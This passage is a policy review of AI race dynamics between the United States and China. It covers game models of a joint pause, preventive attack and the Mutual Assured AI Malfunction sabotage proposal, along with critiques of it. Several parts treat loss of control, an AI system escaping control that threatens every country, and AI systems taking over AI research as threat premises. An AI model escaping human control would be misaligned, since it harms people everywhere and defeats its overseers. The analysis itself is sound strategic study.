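If *c* is larger than the left side, joint restraint is stable too. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, for example, the left side is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 but can hold back together if it is 3. Joint restraint can be stable because it removes *c* entirely. A country that holds back alone still faces all of *c*, so it has no reason to hold back unless it trusts its rival to do the same.

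Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state reduces the danger by pausing even if its rival races, because it might still win and would then win safely. They put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if the winner raced. They value a safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at −*C*, and in the winner-takes-all case they value a rival's safe victory at 0. When there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, their formulas imply that two evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause if *C* is above about 1.6, and that each should pause even if the other races if *C* is above about 8.9.

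The result therefore depends on governments believing that losing control of AI would be much worse than losing the race. It also depends on how far one state leads the other. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, the other state will join a pause only if *C* is above about 3.6. A weaker state has little to lose by risking a race, so a large American lead could make China less willing to stop.

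Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government thinks losing control would be worse than being dominated by a rival.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

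The American government talks as if there were a race. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also quote President Trump, in a report from September 2026, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for the idea in China's public statements or in the available evidence about its investments. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be focusing on spreading AI through its economy while the United States focuses on the most advanced models.

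The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a pause, points to Alibaba as evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence. This is good evidence that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but it does not show that the Chinese government has made doing so a national goal.

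Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no race between states. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies let anyone download many of the leading models. Chinese companies still allow such downloads in late 2026, which would be strange if their government regarded those models as potentially decisive weapons.

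Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that he did not know the intentions of China's leaders, but that the United States should assume they would begin an all-out effort once they saw from rapid progress in AI what was at stake. This fear is Hobbesian because it concerns what a rival might do later, so evidence about China's present plans does little to ease it. Acting on the fear could still create the danger, because Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to race if the United States were openly racing.

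## Preventive attack and mutual sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AGI can try to stop the rival instead of outrunning it. An attack for this purpose would be preventive rather than preemptive.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war if it transformed the balance of power. They set out the variables that shape pressure for preventive war and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. They reach the same conclusion in their later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

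A state that already has AGI may be more likely to attack preventively than a state without it, even though a state that expects to be dominated has more to lose than one that expects to lose a monopoly. The state without AGI would be going to war over a forecast about technology that nobody had built, while the state with AGI would know what the technology could do and might be able to use it to make an attack cheaper and safer.

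The think tank CNAS (2026) divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it alone, and both have it. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the risk of a preventive attack is greater while only one state has AGI than when that state is about to get it. CNAS warns that the phases could be hard to distinguish if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

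In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, infers from the RAND work that explaining powerful AI to leaders could make war more likely, because the danger depends on their believing in it. He doesn't find the case for informing them anyway conclusive.

According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the future of AI, sometimes use military force when they see themselves falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Games are weak evidence about real governments, because the players risk nothing by starting a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that real states would use force to stop a rival in this way.

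### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way to make the threat of sabotage stabilizing. The paper presents MAIM both as the situation great powers are already in and as one they should maintain.

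Their argument has five premises:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it.
2. The state could detect a dangerous project in time.
3. It could disable the project at a tolerable cost.
4. Its threat to do so would be credible, and carrying out the threat would not lead to uncontrolled escalation.
5. The rival would respond by holding back, rather than by hiding its project, protecting it or hurrying to finish.

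*Superintelligence Strategy* gives an example of an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres or their power plants. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. The paper describes physical strikes as probably unnecessary.

To keep such attacks limited, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, so that a rival does not mistake sabotage for the start of a war. States should also build large data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists. Inspections would help states distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets.

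The paper's most unusual recommendation is that states leave their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other's missiles. The paper predicts that the standoff will be temporary and expresses the hope that fear of sabotage will give states a reason to accept inspections.

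### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

A state with second-strike capability can wait, because it could still retaliate after an attack. A state that relied on MAIM would have to act before its rival finished building superintelligence, because a rival with superintelligence might be able to block any attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War by making the constant threat of a first strike into a policy, whereas peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to get away with one.

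The pressure to act early therefore remains, and uncertainty adds to it. Suppose a state believes that its rival will finish between 12 and 24 months from now, with every date equally likely. To keep the chance of acting too late below 10 per cent, it would have to attack within about 13 months, nearly five months before the expected date.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: clear red lines, visible attacks, identifiable attackers, and a shared understanding of how the system works. They are unsure about the other three: whether the ability to retaliate would survive an attack, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether states would keep control of their weapons.

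Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that they drew the nuclear parallel to explain the idea and that their case does not depend on it. Under MAIM, the prospect of losing the project deters states, so neither retaliation nor knowledge of who carried out an attack is required. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

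Iran is a poor precedent, however, because it has no nuclear weapons. China had none either when American officials considered attacking its programme in 1963 and 1964. These cases are weak evidence of whether such threats would work between nuclear powers. In the attacks on Iran's programme, a state also carried out its threats, which successful deterrence would have made unnecessary.

### Whether a rival's superintelligence would threaten survival

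Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would allow one state to dominate the world. They point to China's small lag, the ease of stealing models, and the resilience of nuclear forces, which Fearon also cites.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become enormous if AI systems took over AI research entirely, a process they call an "intelligence recursion". *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. Leading AI companies are planning for such a process, and Hendrycks and Khoja say states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

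Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Many discoveries would take years to validate or manufacture, so there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on the others. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

An AI system that escaped control could threaten every country, including allies of the state that built it, so a government could fear a rival's project even if it trusted its own nuclear deterrent. But that government would have the same reason to stop its own project, so the fear would support joint restraint as much as sabotage.

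### Whether a state could detect the project in time

David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Three concern red lines. A rival must be unable to reach the dangerous capability without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to see it cross, and the threatening state must be able to explain where the line is.

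Hendrycks proposes a red line at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. Abecassis objects that this line comes very late and leaves little margin for error, since the research might move too fast for anyone to respond. A rival could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Moving the line earlier would not solve the problem, because an AI system that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too.

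Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

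Evidence from 2026 supports Abecassis's worry about small steps. OpenAI's agents took over a growing share of research tasks during the year, with no obvious point at which to draw a red line. Even METR, which had access inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much research there had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less access.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would struggle to observe each other's progress as well as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would help by giving states a reason to accept inspections.

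Abecassis finds MAIM's reliance on threats circular, because a state would get information by threatening sabotage but needs good information to threaten it at the right moment. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspections to check compliance with an agreement could expose military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would require military systems to be visibly different from civilian ones, for example by using distinct hardware.

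### Whether sabotage would work

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr criticised MAIM in an earlier RAND essay, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. In Mazarr's summary, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

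Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, because developers could go back to an earlier version and continue. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and AI development slows but never stops.

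Hendrycks and Khoja consider the most advanced AI unusually easy to disrupt. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

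Both sides could be right, because a delay might be enough. If the leader is six months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months removes the lead. But the weaker state would have to keep sabotaging the leader for as long as the leader kept trying to pull ahead, and each attack would risk escalation.

### Whether the threat is credible

Sabotage could bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments also regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and would regard missile strikes on data centres as outrageous.

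Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They see threatening to sabotage a bid for total dominance as self-defence, because the bid itself is the aggressive act.

The power grid example used to defend MAIM also creates a problem for it. If a vague threat of nuclear retaliation has deterred cyberattacks on American infrastructure, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. MAIM depends on the threat of such sabotage, so stronger evidence that deterrence works without precise red lines makes that threat less credible.

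Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage stopped working, states would have only missile strikes left to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss that paper, but they come closest to answering it when they argue that a state could not protect its projects in the near term without giving up much of its competitiveness. That would not answer the warning if states could eventually protect their projects with less loss of competitiveness.

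### Whether the threatened state would hold back

Rehman and his co-authors argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys the programme, so it may as well continue. Suppose winning is worth 100, holding back is worth 0, and sabotage stops nine projects in ten. Trying is then worth 10 minus 90 per cent of the loss from failure, so a state should try if that loss is less than about 11. Wasted investment alone might not deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

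Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on wider punishment, including attacks unrelated to AI, which would make escalation much more dangerous. He acknowledges that a cautious government might still hold back if it thought failure was very likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would continue regardless of the consequences. A state that did would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This makes MAIM a way to slow a race, which is a more modest claim than that it would prevent one. They also concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

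Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later assigned probabilities to the steps of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its authors predict.

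The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China seriously disrupts American AI and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how MAIM could fail after attacks have begun. Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which need not lead to war, so the figures do not directly contradict Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely.

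### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

American chip controls already slow a rival without force. A rule that took effect in November 2026 extended them to advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, considers how a state could dissuade others from attacking its AGI project. Denial means making an attack seem unlikely to succeed, by hiding facilities, strengthening them and making them easier to restore. Punishment means threatening to retaliate, which works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to blame. Reassurance means making peace more attractive, for example through openness or an agreement to share technology.

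Sharing technology would be the kind of transfer that Fearon thinks could solve the commitment problem. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to his game models of the race can create conditions in which states cooperate to limit the spread of AGI.

Mazarr combines reassurance with denial in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect its own AI infrastructure. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

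Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give its adversaries. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however it develops, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

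These RAND strategies would protect the same data centres that MAIM would leave exposed. If AI progress is gradual, protection reduces the temptation to attack without giving either side a chance to pull far ahead. If one state could suddenly pull ahead, its rival might see new defences as preparation for doing so and attack before they were finished. Burying a large data centre would add years to its construction, giving a frightened rival plenty of time to decide whether to attack.
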